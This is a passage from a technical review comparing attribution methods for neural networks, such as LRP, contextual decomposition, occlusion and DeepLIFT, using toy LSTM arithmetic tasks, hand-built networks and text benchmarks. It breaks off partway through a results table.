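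Arras and colleagues added a mathematical argument in their chapter on LSTMs. They approximate the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot k$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal, sigm is the gate's function, and $k$ is a constant. They then look for the nearest point where $\hat R$ is zero and ask which input has to change to get from there to the actual values. The gate's function never reaches zero, so the product can only vanish if $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point leaves $z_g$ as it is. Only the signal has changed, so the signal gets all the relevance.

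The argument isn't exact for an ordinary LSTM, because it uses the slope of tanh at zero. With $z_s = 2$, the signal gets credit in proportion to 2, although $\tanh(2)$ is only 0.96. The argument is exact if the network uses a linear function or ReLU instead of tanh for the signal.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues themselves warn, however, that using gates without giving them relevance may lead to inconsistencies. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects LRP-all for its network, which combines a signal and a gate to compute attention weights for brain scans. Because both factors help determine these weights, the paper uses a rule that gives relevance to each.

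### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed contextual decomposition (CD) specifically for LSTMs. The user picks a word or phrase, and CD runs the network forward, splitting each cell's memory and output into a part $\beta$ that comes from the chosen phrase alone and a part $\gamma$ that contains everything else. The phrase's relevance is its part of the final output, $w\cdot\beta_T$, where $w$ are the weights of the output layer.

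The split is easy for a sum but not for a curved function such as tanh, because $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$ is not $\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_2)$. CD therefore adds the terms in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result, much as the Shapley value does. For two terms, the first one gets

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

CD writes both gates and signals as sums, then multiplies them out. Products that involve only the chosen phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to $\beta$. Products that mix the phrase with other words go to $\gamma$, so the phrase gets no credit for its interactions with the rest of the sentence. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on CD, points out that the decomposition is approximate and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is another source of error.

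CD did well in its original tests. Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores on film reviews with the weights of a logistic regression on word counts. The correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. CD was also the only one of the five methods to mark "favorite" as positive in the phrase "used to be my favorite".

Arras and colleagues object to the comparison with logistic regression because that model ignores word order, while an LSTM can use it. A method could therefore match the regression weights closely and still misrepresent how the LSTM uses word order.

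### Results

The table shows the averages over the 50 networks for each task, in percent.

| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second number | Addition: share | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
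| LRP-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

A method that spread its relevance evenly over all 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% of it on the two numbers. LRP-prop and LRP-abs did no better than that on subtraction and barely better on addition.

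The squared gaps support the same conclusion. On addition, they were 0.0024 for Gradient×Input, 0.0002 or less for occlusion, LRP-all and CD, and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the other LRP rules. Giving both numbers a relevance of zero would have produced a squared gap of about 1.17. On subtraction, the squared gaps were 0.0006 for Gradient×Input, 0.0008 for LRP-all, and 0.04 or 0.05 for all the other methods, compared with 0.042 for giving both numbers zero.

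The forget gate may explain much of the failure of the three weaker LRP rules. The old memory passes through this gate at every step, and under LRP-half the gate receives half of the memory's relevance, so after ten steps less than a thousandth is left for an early number. The rest goes to whatever set the gates, including the inputs that the network should ignore. This fits the table, where all three rules track the second number better than the first on both tasks.

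CD's results on subtraction also varied widely between networks. The standard deviation of its correlation was 39 points for the first number and 29 for the second, although all 50 networks had learned the same task almost perfectly. Occlusion's standard deviation was 19 points for the second number. A researcher who tested either method on a single trained network could have formed a much better or worse impression of it.

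Arras and colleagues don't give figures for plain Gradient, which they say performed poorly. This is expected because the slope in a sum is the same whatever the number is, so the squared slope cannot show how large the number was. Arras and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP because these methods rely on sampling or other additional information, and integrated gradients because it had done worse than CD and LRP in earlier comparisons. The test does not cover the methods that the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues relied on most.

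### Why order makes the test harder

To add two numbers, a network only has to sum the top row, whichever number comes first. To subtract, it has to treat the same number differently depending on its position. For example, 0.6 counts as 0.6 if it comes first and as −0.6 if it comes second. The input is the same in both cases and only the contents of the memory differ, so the network must use the memory and the gates to change how it handles the second number.

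Arras and colleagues think occlusion fails because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so blanking one makes the sequence out-of-distribution and the network's output unreliable.

Occlusion could fail on subtraction even without such confusion. Suppose a network always adds the first number it receives and subtracts the next, so that it outputs 0.3 for 0.9 and 0.6. If occlusion blanks the 0.9, the network treats the 0.6 as the first number and outputs 0.6. The 0.9 then gets a relevance of $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$ instead of 0.9. For such a network, the correlations would be about 45% for the first number and −100% for the second. The actual values were 99% and −69%, so the trained networks evidently reacted to the missing number differently, which is consistent with the diagnosis of confusion.

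However, the diagnosis doesn't explain why three quarters of the relevance fell on the other steps. When occlusion blanks one of those steps, both relevant numbers remain, but the blanked step becomes a pair of zeros, which never occurred in the training data. The networks may have learned to use a number in the bottom row as a sign that there was nothing to subtract. If so, occlusion detected a real dependence that the expected relevance of zero doesn't account for.

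Arras and colleagues suspect that CD's problem is saturation. A gate or signal is saturated when its weighted sum is so large that changing the sum hardly changes its value. If a number contributes 4 to the weighted sum and everything else also contributes 4, the result is $\tanh(8) \approx 1$. Without the number it would still be $\tanh(4) \approx 0.999$, yet CD's formula for two terms gives the number half the credit. Gates use a different function, but it flattens in the same way, so CD can give the number half the credit for opening a gate that would have been open anyway.

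CD's treatment of interactions may also contribute. The second number counts negatively only because another number came before it, so its minus sign comes from an interaction between the two. CD puts such interactions in $\gamma$, which doesn't count towards the number's relevance. Neither problem needs to arise on addition, where each number has the same effect whatever else is in the sequence.

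Gradient×Input passed both tests, but gates can distort its relevance scores too. *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to a newer family of gated sequence models called Mamba, explains that if the signal and the gate both depend on the input, the slope of their product includes the effect of each, and multiplying by the input counts the relevance twice. For example, if both equal the input $x$, the output is $x^2$. At $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so Gradient×Input gives $6 \times 3 = 18$. The small squared gaps for Gradient×Input on the arithmetic tasks suggest that the network carried the numbers mainly through the signal, and that the gates responded little to their exact size.

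### When contributions cancel

The formula for a single cell divides by the final memory, which is a problem if the memory is close to zero. This rarely happened in the subtraction test, because two random decimals are seldom exactly equal, so Arras and colleagues could leave out LRP's stabilizer $\epsilon$.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested a case where contributions often cancel. Hao set the weights by hand instead of training them, so there was no doubt about how the networks worked. One network had a single cell that added a fixed amount for each "a" and subtracted the same amount for each "b". The network returned "true" if there were more a's than b's. All letters should therefore get scores of about the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b".

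Gradient×Input and integrated gradients matched this expectation. Occlusion got the signs right but gave smaller scores to the less frequent letter. LRP, with the LRP-all rule for gates, gave zero to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. For example, the first two letters of "abaab" cancel and leave the memory at zero, so LRP passes no relevance back to them, even though each changed the counter.

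To check this explanation, Hao loosened the gates so that the memory did not return exactly to zero, and applied LRP to 1,000 random strings with at least one balanced opening. When about 0.00002 was left in the memory on average, LRP still gave these openings zero relevance in 92% of the strings. This is expected, because Hao's stabilizer of 0.001 is so much larger than the remaining memory that only about 2% of the relevance gets through. When the average was 0.0087, the openings received zero relevance in just 0.2% of the strings, but the network classified only 90% of the strings correctly.

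So LRP-all can fail on a counter just as simple as the subtraction network if the numbers happen to cancel. All five methods that Hao tested gave wrong scores on at least one of the four hand-built networks.

### More memory cells

Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all's results on the arithmetic tasks get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. They give no figures, so it is unclear how quickly this happens. They suggest that a larger network may also use its gates to store the values of the numbers. LRP-all gives gates no relevance, so it would miss any information that reached the output through them.

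They add that the same thing can happen on addition if all the numbers are positive. A gate's value is never negative, so it can carry positive numbers but is badly suited to a mix of positive and negative ones. Using one cell and signed numbers made the addition test easier for LRP-all, a rule that three of the four researchers had helped to propose two years earlier. The other LRP rules still failed, but this limits how far LRP-all's near-perfect scores apply to ordinary LSTMs, which have dozens or hundreds of cells.

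A second experiment in the chapter shows a gate carrying important information. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a money bag. The agent receives its reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the whole sequence of moves, then used LRP to find which events had earned it. The network had learned to store the money bag event and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter.

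In the example games shown, LRP-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the money bag, without which the coins would have been worthless. LRP-prop and LRP-half, which had failed both arithmetic tests, detected the bag and the moves that led to it, although a little relevance got stuck in the cell. However, the network was not a standard LSTM. It had no forget gate to reduce relevance at every step, and its signals were always positive, so the opposite signs that distort LRP-prop's scores in an ordinary cell could not occur.

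## What failing a simple test shows, and what passing does not

Three of the seven methods failed both arithmetic tasks, and occlusion and CD failed subtraction. Few people need to explain a network that subtracts one number from another, so these results matter only if we can learn something from them about larger networks, where nobody knows the correct scores.

### From one memory cell to a real network

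Arras and colleagues describe their task as a necessary but not sufficient requirement for trusting a method in a more complex setting. Their reasoning amounts to this:

1. Researchers know what relevance each number in the toy task should get.
2. The network has learned the task, so badly wrong scores are the method's fault.
3. A method that works on large networks also works on a tiny network of the same kind.
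4. Therefore, a method that gives badly wrong scores on the tiny network does not work on large ones.

If a method fails on a toy network, we can infer that it will fail on a real one only by assuming that a method which works on large networks also works on tiny ones. There is good reason to believe this, because a large LSTM consists of the same sums, gates and memories as a small one, and LRP treats each of them separately. A rule that divides relevance badly at one gate will probably do so wherever a similar gate occurs.

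A failure on one cell refutes the claim that a method works on every LSTM, but it doesn't prove that the method fails on the LSTMs people use. In their chapter, Arras and colleagues only "postulate" that a method failing on the smallest possible model is "generally a less suited method". This claim is weaker than calling the test necessary, and easier to defend.

The weaker claim is that failure is evidence against a method. The strength of that evidence depends on how often reliable methods fail compared with unreliable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all methods are reliable on large networks, and that 10% of the reliable methods and 60% of the unreliable ones fail the toy test. A method that fails then has a 14% chance of being reliable, and a method that passes has a 69% chance. Passing is weaker evidence because many unreliable methods also pass. If reliable and unreliable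 methods failed equally often, the test would not help us distinguish them.

Arras and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. When they deleted words from real film reviews, the three LRP rules that had failed both arithmetic tasks again did little better than chance, but occlusion and CD did well. A useful method might fail a toy test for several reasons.

### The expected scores depend on the baseline

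Consider the subtraction 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The expected scores of 0.9 and −0.6 measure each number from zero. But the numbers in this task always lie between 0.5 and 1, so a user might prefer to measure them from their average, 0.75. Sarpong and Commey list zero, the average and a sample from the training data among the common baselines. If the baseline values of the two numbers are $b_a$ and $b_b$, the correct scores for subtraction are

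$$R_a = n_a - b_a, \qquad R_b = -(n_b - b_b)$$

The table shows the scores for three baselines. The last is an invented training sequence whose two numbers are 0.8 and 0.5.

| Baseline | Relevance of 0.9 | Relevance of 0.6 | Sum | Squared gap to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average (0.75) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Training sequence | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |

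With the average as baseline, the second number counts towards the result, because subtracting 0.6 leaves more than subtracting the average, 0.75, would. With zero as baseline, it counts against the result. Both explanations are correct, and both pass all three published measures. The correlations are 100% and −100% with any fixed baseline. The two numbers get all the relevance, because the other steps have no effect on the result. Both pairs of scores sum to 0.3.

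The sums match only because the average is the same for both numbers. In general, the scores sum to $y - (b_a - b_b)$. The explanation based on the training sequence correctly accounts for the difference between two sequences that both give 0.3, but the squared gap counts it as an error. A poor result on that measure alone may therefore reflect the choice of baseline.

Other measures depend on the baseline even more. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built *XAI-Units*, a collection of small tests that pair artificial data with networks whose inner workings they know. They derived the expected scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and most of these tests score a method by its mean squared error. By that standard, the average-baseline explanation of 0.9 − 0.6 would be wrong by 0.75 on each number. Such a test is fair only if the method and the expected scores use the same baseline.

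The choice of baseline cannot explain the worst results on subtraction. With any fixed baseline, the first number's relevance should correlate perfectly with its value, but under LRP-prop the correlation was 3%. LRP-prop also assigned 85% of the relevance to steps that do not affect the correct answer.

### The network may not compute the target function

The task defines a target function, $n_a - n_b$. The trained network matches this function closely on sequences like those in the training data, but it may differ widely from the function on other sequences, and the low test error would not show this.

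Occlusion runs the network on such sequences. It gives 0.9 the expected relevance only if the network outputs −0.6 when that number is blank. Training didn't require this, and the task doesn't define an answer for a sequence with only one number. If the network outputs something else, the relevance is wrong for subtraction but still accurately measures how the network reacts to the blank.

Hao's hand-built networks show this clearly because their workings are known. One task was to decide whether a string contains any of four pairs, with other letters allowed in between: "a" then "b", "b" then "c", "c" then "d", or "d" then "c". In "acb", only "a" and "b" form such a pair, so "c" should get no relevance. One of the networks keeps a state that it updates after each letter. Blanking a letter resets this network to its starting state, so only the letters after the blank count. If occlusion blanks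 the "c", only the "b" counts, and the network's answer changes. Occlusion therefore gives relevance to "c", which is true of how the network reacts to a blank but misleading about how it classified "acb".

The expected answer can also be wrong about ordinary inputs. Graph networks classify the points in a web of connections. Researchers who test explanations of these networks often attach a small "house" to a larger graph and treat the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a square or a triangle alone led to the correct class almost as reliably as the whole house. A method that highlights only the triangle would score badly even if the network used nothing else. The paper suggests searching for the smallest shape that a particular trained network needs and using that as the expected answer.

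*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the known explanation of the data can't be used to judge a method if the network predicts poorly or gets its answers in an unexpected way. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) uses the term "blame problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether the explanation or the model is at fault, and finds this problem in every type of evaluation except those that take the expected answer from an interpretable model.

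This objection explains why occlusion might fail, but it doesn't make occlusion a good choice for someone who wants to know how the network handled the full sequence. A researcher could test the objection by also training networks on sequences with one number missing, each labelled with the correct answer. If occlusion then passed, unfamiliar inputs would be the likely cause of its earlier failure. The objection doesn't apply to LRP and CD, since both work from the network's computation on the original sequence.

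### A tiny network may be untypical

Building a network by hand removes doubts about what it computes, but may make it less like the networks people use. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on their hand-built networks may not carry over to the real world. In one of their tests, some features cancel the effect of others. As a medical example, they note that a normal temperature usually suggests a lower risk of death but means little if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.

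They ran this test on hand-built networks and on trained networks with three layers of 100 neurons. The table shows the mean squared error of some of the methods, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.055 | 0.068 |
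| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The three methods that rely on gradients or similar backward passes did better on the trained networks, even though those networks had not learned the task perfectly. In the hand-built network, the conflict reduces the slopes in the hidden layer to zero, so neither feature gets any relevance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, some of which still pass a signal back. If so, the weakness is more visible in the small network than in larger ones, where redundancy partly hides it.

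Saturation can have a similar effect. Hao built several versions of a network that counts letters, with step sizes of $\tanh(u)$. At $u = 8$ the function is almost flat, and Gradient×Input gave every letter a score of zero. The versions with $u = 8$, 16 and 64 classified every string identically, and their step sizes differed by less than 0.001. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores to letters in all three, but the scores differed visibly between versions. So a designer who picks a large $u$ to make a network behave cleanly may cause a failure that would not occur at $u = 1$.

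Results on transformers are the most direct challenge to generalizing from toy networks to real ones. Attention in a transformer multiplies two quantities, much as a gate multiplies a signal, so LRP again needs a rule for products. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP, uses the LRP-half rule, which gives half the relevance to each factor and failed both arithmetic tests. Yet *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that AttnLRP performed best in a comparison with attention-based methods, gradient-based methods and an older version of LRP. The older version treats attention weights as constants and gives them no relevance, much as LRP-all treats gates.

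So the kind of rule that failed the test on one memory cell did better here than the kind that passed. This doesn't show that equal division was the reason, because AttnLRP also has a new rule for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Nor does coming first in a comparison show that a method's relevance scores are correct. Equal division plausibly does less damage in a transformer than in an LSTM. In an LSTM, the relevance of an early number may be halved at every later step, while in a transformer the number of halvings depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. Attention weights may also carry information, in which case a method should assign them some relevance.

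Researchers have not settled on one LRP rule for transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes both AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which passes no relevance through the attention weights.

These cases weaken the claim that passing a toy test is strictly necessary. A failure is still a concern, because a large network may contain the same computation that caused it, and a user looking at a single explanation can't tell. Hao makes the more general point that, in practice, we do not know what kind of computation trained networks use, so we cannot know whether a method suits them. Someone who defends a method that failed on one cell should be able to show where its errors shrink as the network grows. The comparison on transformers does not show this for LRP-half, because it involves a different type of network.

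### The method may answer another question

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) had already argued in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that explanation methods should work "in the limit of simplicity", meaning for linear models. Their test model has two weights, compared with the 17 parameters of the arithmetic networks. Gradient×Input and LRP, including the variants that passed the subtraction test, fail on this model.

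Like the noise-cancelling detector described earlier, their model subtracts an input of pure noise from an input of signal plus noise. Suppose the signal is 0.5 and the noise is 2, so the inputs are 2.5 and 2 and the output is 0.5. The correct scores depend on what one wants to know:

| Question | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output react to a small increase in this input? | 1 | −1 |
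| What did this input add to the sum? | 2.5 | −2 |
| What did the signal in this input add to the sum? | 0.5 | 0 |

The slope measures how the output changes when an input increases slightly. Gradient×Input and LRP both give 2.5 and −2, exactly the amounts the inputs added. Kindermans and colleagues want the contribution of the signal, and by that standard both methods fail because they also assign relevance to the noise.

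The network and this input alone are not enough to answer their question. The same weights would be correct for data in which the first input is pure noise and the second is that noise minus the signal. The inputs 2.5 and 2 could then come from a noise of 2.5 and a signal of 0.5, and the second input should get all the credit. The network, inputs and output are the same for both kinds of data, but the correct scores change from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5. Kindermans and colleagues solve this with PatternAttribution, a method that uses both the network and an estimate of the signal from training data.

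This failure should not count against a method presented only as a way to divide up the output. Plain Gradient's results on the arithmetic tasks should not count against it either, because equal squared slopes correctly measure sensitivity there.

Even a question about removing inputs can have more than one reasonable answer. In the string "aacb", one "a" before the "b" is enough to make the answer true. On one of Hao's networks, occlusion and Gradient×Input gave both a's a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the other in place. These scores are correct if the question is whether each "a" was needed, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the answer would still be true with both removed.

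This defence is only convincing if the method's developers stated before the test what question the method was meant to answer. LRP is meant to divide the output among the inputs, and the arithmetic tasks test exactly this, so the defence does not apply to the three LRP variants that failed. It partly applies to CD, which deliberately leaves interactions out of a word's relevance, because subtraction may depend on an interaction between the numbers. But people who use CD to explain a phrase such as "not good" usually want to know about such interactions.

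### Why a pass proves little

A rule that ignores the network and gives each step its top-row number as relevance would pass the addition test, even though it explains nothing about the network. It would get perfect correlations, put all the relevance on the two correct steps and match the output almost exactly. To pass the subtraction test as well, it would only have to reverse the sign of the second number.

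Gradient×Input and LRP-all do use the network, so their passes mean more than this. But in both arithmetic tasks the answer is a linear function of the numbers, and Gradient×Input gives exact contributions for linear functions. Gradient×Input does badly on a simple network for logical OR, where the answer is true if any input is true. Once one input is true, changing another makes no difference. On Lee and colleagues' hand-built version, Gradient×Input had a mean squared error of 3.29, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had no error.

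LRP-all also passed both tasks, but its results got worse with more memory cells, and it gave no relevance to the money bag in the coin game. Hao found a similar omission in a network that looks for pairs of letters by counting. In "acb", LRP gave relevance to "b" but not to "a". The "b" raises the counter that determines the answer, and the "a" only enables it to do so. LRP's score reflects this mechanism, but a user would not learn from it that the "a" was needed.

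Gradient×Input and LRP can also disagree after passing the same test. Hao built a network that predicts the next closing bracket in a string such as "[(", where the last open bracket determines the answer. Gradient×Input gave every bracket a score of zero because the network was saturated, while LRP highlighted the correct bracket.

Arras and colleagues say that passing the subtraction test does not make a method suitable for any complex task. Passing does rule out the kind of gross error that LRP-prop made, at least for networks similar to the one tested.

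### When a failure should count against a method

A failure should count against a method only if researchers have verified that the network learned the task. A low error on new sequences is enough evidence for a method that uses only the original input. For occlusion, SHAP or LIME, researchers also need to check the network's answers on the altered inputs, because the scores depend on those answers. If the network may have found a shortcut, such as the triangle in the house, they need to check which parts of the input it uses.

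The test must also measure what the method is meant to measure, relative to the same baseline. Otherwise a method can fail the test even though its results are correct.

Finally, the failure should repeat across separately trained networks, which can be checked in the arithmetic test because it used 50 of them. In subtraction, LRP-prop gave the two numbers a low share of the relevance, and that share had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points across networks, so the method failed on practically every one. CD's results varied far more, but its average correlation with the first number was still more than three standard deviations from the correct value, so that failure was general too. For the second number, CD may have come close to the correct value on some networks.

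Repeating a test on more networks does not rule out a software error, which can affect every network in the same way. Lee and colleagues found such an error in Captum, a popular software library, when they used it to test DeepLIFT. Some inputs in their test raised the scores of all classes equally and so could not affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should have given these inputs no more relevance than the useful ones, but its average error was 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the class scores, before they are converted to probabilities, and then normalizing the results. Captum normalized the results only when the user explained the probabilities. When Lee and colleagues followed the original recommendation, the error fell to zero.

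## Tests in text, where the evidence is known from how the text was made

Networks that process ordinary language are far larger than those in the arithmetic tests, and nobody can write down the correct relevance of every word in a film review. But researchers can choose or alter a text so they know where the evidence for a class is. They then have to assume, or check, that the network uses this evidence.

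### Documents spliced from different classes

Poerner and colleagues built hybrid documents from two collections: the 20 newsgroups posts and Yelp reviews of businesses, which are positive or negative. After training a network on ordinary documents, they proceeded as follows:

1. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled these and joined them ten at a time. Each sentence kept the label of its original document.
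2. The network classified the hybrid document. If no sentence had the predicted label, they discarded the document.
3. They applied an explanation method to the predicted class and found the word with the highest score.
4. They counted a hit if this word came from a sentence with the predicted label.

The share of hits is the method's pointing game accuracy. Suppose a hybrid contains two sentences from the electronics group and eight from other groups, and the network predicts electronics. Any word in the two electronics sentences then counts as a hit, including a surname such as "Kolstad", which the human annotator had left out.

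Choosing a word at random gets a hit on 19% to 22% of newsgroup hybrids, but on 66% to 70% of Yelp hybrids. The rate is higher on Yelp because it has only two classes, and the network tends to choose the one with more support in the document. If the two labels are equally common overall and the network always predicts whichever has more sentences in the document, about 62% of the sentences have the predicted label on average. An accuracy of 68% is therefore no better than chance on Yelp, but far above chance on newsgroups.

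### DeepLIFT and LIMSSE

Two of the methods in this comparison need a fuller introduction. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network as LRP does, but it explains the difference between the output and the output on a baseline input. Poerner and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline and the following rule (without its stabilizer):

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij} - \bar a_i w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar z_j}\,R_j$$

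The bars mark values from the baseline run. A neuron's bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and absorbs no relevance.

This helps with the function $1-\max(0,1-x)$, where LRP assigned all the relevance to a bias. When $x$ goes from the baseline of 0 to 2, the hidden neuron's sum $1-x$ falls from 1 to −1, and the whole change is due to $x$. DeepLIFT therefore gives $x$ a relevance of 1, as integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods converge when the input changes in small steps.

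LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' own variant of LIME. LIME's random omissions suit classifiers that ignore word order. LIMSSE instead draws 3,000 unbroken snippets of one to six words from the text, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$\hat{\mathbf v} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\mathbf v}\sum_n \big(\mathbf z_n\cdot\mathbf v - f(\mathbf Z_n)\big)^2$$

Here $\mathbf Z_n$ is a snippet, $\mathbf z_n$ records which words of the text it contains, and $\hat{\mathbf v}$ holds the relevance scores. A version that used only each snippet's predicted class, without the score, did worse.

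### Subject and verb

The second test uses the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject in number. In "The letters from the bank are", the plural "letters" requires "are", although the singular "bank" is closer to the verb. The network reads everything before the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. If the prediction is correct, the explanation method gets a hit when it gives the subject its highest score.

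The sentences come from Wikipedia, and a parser (a program that analyses grammar) marked their subjects. The network processes them unaltered, whereas a hybrid document jumps from one topic to another. An earlier study by Linzen and colleagues showed that an LSTM can predict whether a verb is singular or plural with over 99% accuracy.

Poerner and colleagues ran the hybrid test on five networks per collection: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated network), a CNN (which detects patterns in short windows of words), and two networks that combine such windows with gates. They ran the agreement test on all of these except the CNN. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the networks, in percent. The LIMSSE results are for the version that fits the class score.

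| Method | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 61–70 | 25–79 | 19–63 |
| Gradient×Input | 77–88 | 59–89 | 56–81 |
| Integrated gradients | 84–90 | 60–89 | 78–90 |
| Occlusion | 61–84 | 60–82 | 85–91 |
| LRP | 84–92 | 79–89 | 86–91 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94 | 78–89 | 85–91 |
| LIMSSE | 91–94 | 83–89 | 62–67 |
| Random word | 66–70 | 19–22 | 27 |
| Last word | – | – | 66–67 |

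LIMSSE did best on most of the hybrid documents, but on agreement it did no better than a rule that always picks the last word, because it relies on short snippets taken out of context. In "The letters that my neighbour in the next building received", no six-word snippet reaches from "letters" to the end. On its own, the snippet "the next building" takes a singular verb, so LIMSSE records it as evidence for the singular, even if the network did not use it when processing the full sentence. Poerner and colleagues expect LIMSSE to be unsuited to such tasks.

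The last-word rule succeeds so often because the subject comes directly before the verb in about two thirds of the sentences. Even if LRP found the subject in all of these, it must also have found at least 59% of the more distant subjects on the LSTM, and at least 70% on the other networks, to reach its totals.

Occlusion showed the opposite pattern from LIMSSE. It did well on agreement, where one word usually decides the answer, but fell below random choice on the CNN for Yelp. In a review with several words of praise, blanking one leaves the rest, so the score may hardly change. Someone who ran only one of the two tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both methods.

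Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only where short phrases decide the class. Their versions of LRP and DeepLIFT give no relevance to gates, the same rule that passed the arithmetic tests.

Another test used sentences where the network had predicted the wrong verb form. If the network expects "is" after "The letters from the bank", the highest score should fall on a singular noun, such as "bank". LRP and DeepLIFT did this in only 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 12% or 13% for a word chosen at random. This is disappointing, because engineers often want an explanation when the network is wrong.

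### When the expected answer is wrong

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that their expected answers have exceptions. A positive review may include a complaint, and almost certainly includes neutral sentences. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, but it is not the subject. They advise readers not to take the absolute accuracies too seriously, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

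That is true if the exceptions lower every method's score by about the same amount. But if a network relies on the word "few", a method that correctly highlights it loses a point, while a method that tends to highlight nouns gains one.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, points out that Poerner and colleagues assume the network behaves in an interpretable way and use that assumption to judge explanation methods. Hao did the reverse, using LRP to find out whether an LSTM language model, trained to predict the next word, matches verbs with their subjects. The test sentences followed fixed templates.

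On the simplest template, "The senators laugh", the model always preferred the right verb form, but LRP gave the subject the largest score in absolute value in only 65% of cases. Choosing randomly between "The" and "senators" would pick the subject 50% of the time. For sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", LRP scored the subject highest in 16% of cases. The word "the" often scored about as high as the nouns or higher.

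LRP may be right to give "the" relevance, even though the word has no singular or plural form. When Hao capitalized the first word of each sentence, the model's accuracy on sentences like "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs" rose from 65% to 84%. Hao suggests that a capital "The" helps the model identify the subject. Across templates, LRP also found the subject more often where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.65. Hao takes this as evidence that the model identifies subjects, but that argument assumes LRP is reliable.

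### Planted shortcuts

One way out is to give the network a cue and verify that it uses it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, here called A, B and C, and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Rule |
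|---|---|
| Single token | A means the first class, B means the second |
| Token in context | A and B have these meanings only if C is also present |
| Ordered pair | A before B means the first class, B before A the second |

To make each example, they took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. A glowing review could therefore get the label "negative". They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts and kept the original labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

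They then trained pairs of networks of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The networks trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance. So the first group had learned the rule, and nothing else in these texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, training with the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks could still do the original task.

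This check is much stronger than the assumption behind the agreement test. A review's real sentiment could still move the score a little, so the check doesn't prove that the network gives no weight to the other words. To reduce this doubt, the researchers also tried texts in which the shortcut reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

A method's precision is the percentage of its top-scored tokens that are shortcut tokens. Only the top token counts for the first rule, and the top two count for the others. The table shows the range of precision across the three datasets for an LSTM and BERT, a transformer that Google trained on a large body of text. LIME used 3,000 altered texts per explanation.

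| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the slope vector) | 37–100 | 50–56 | 99 | 87–100 |
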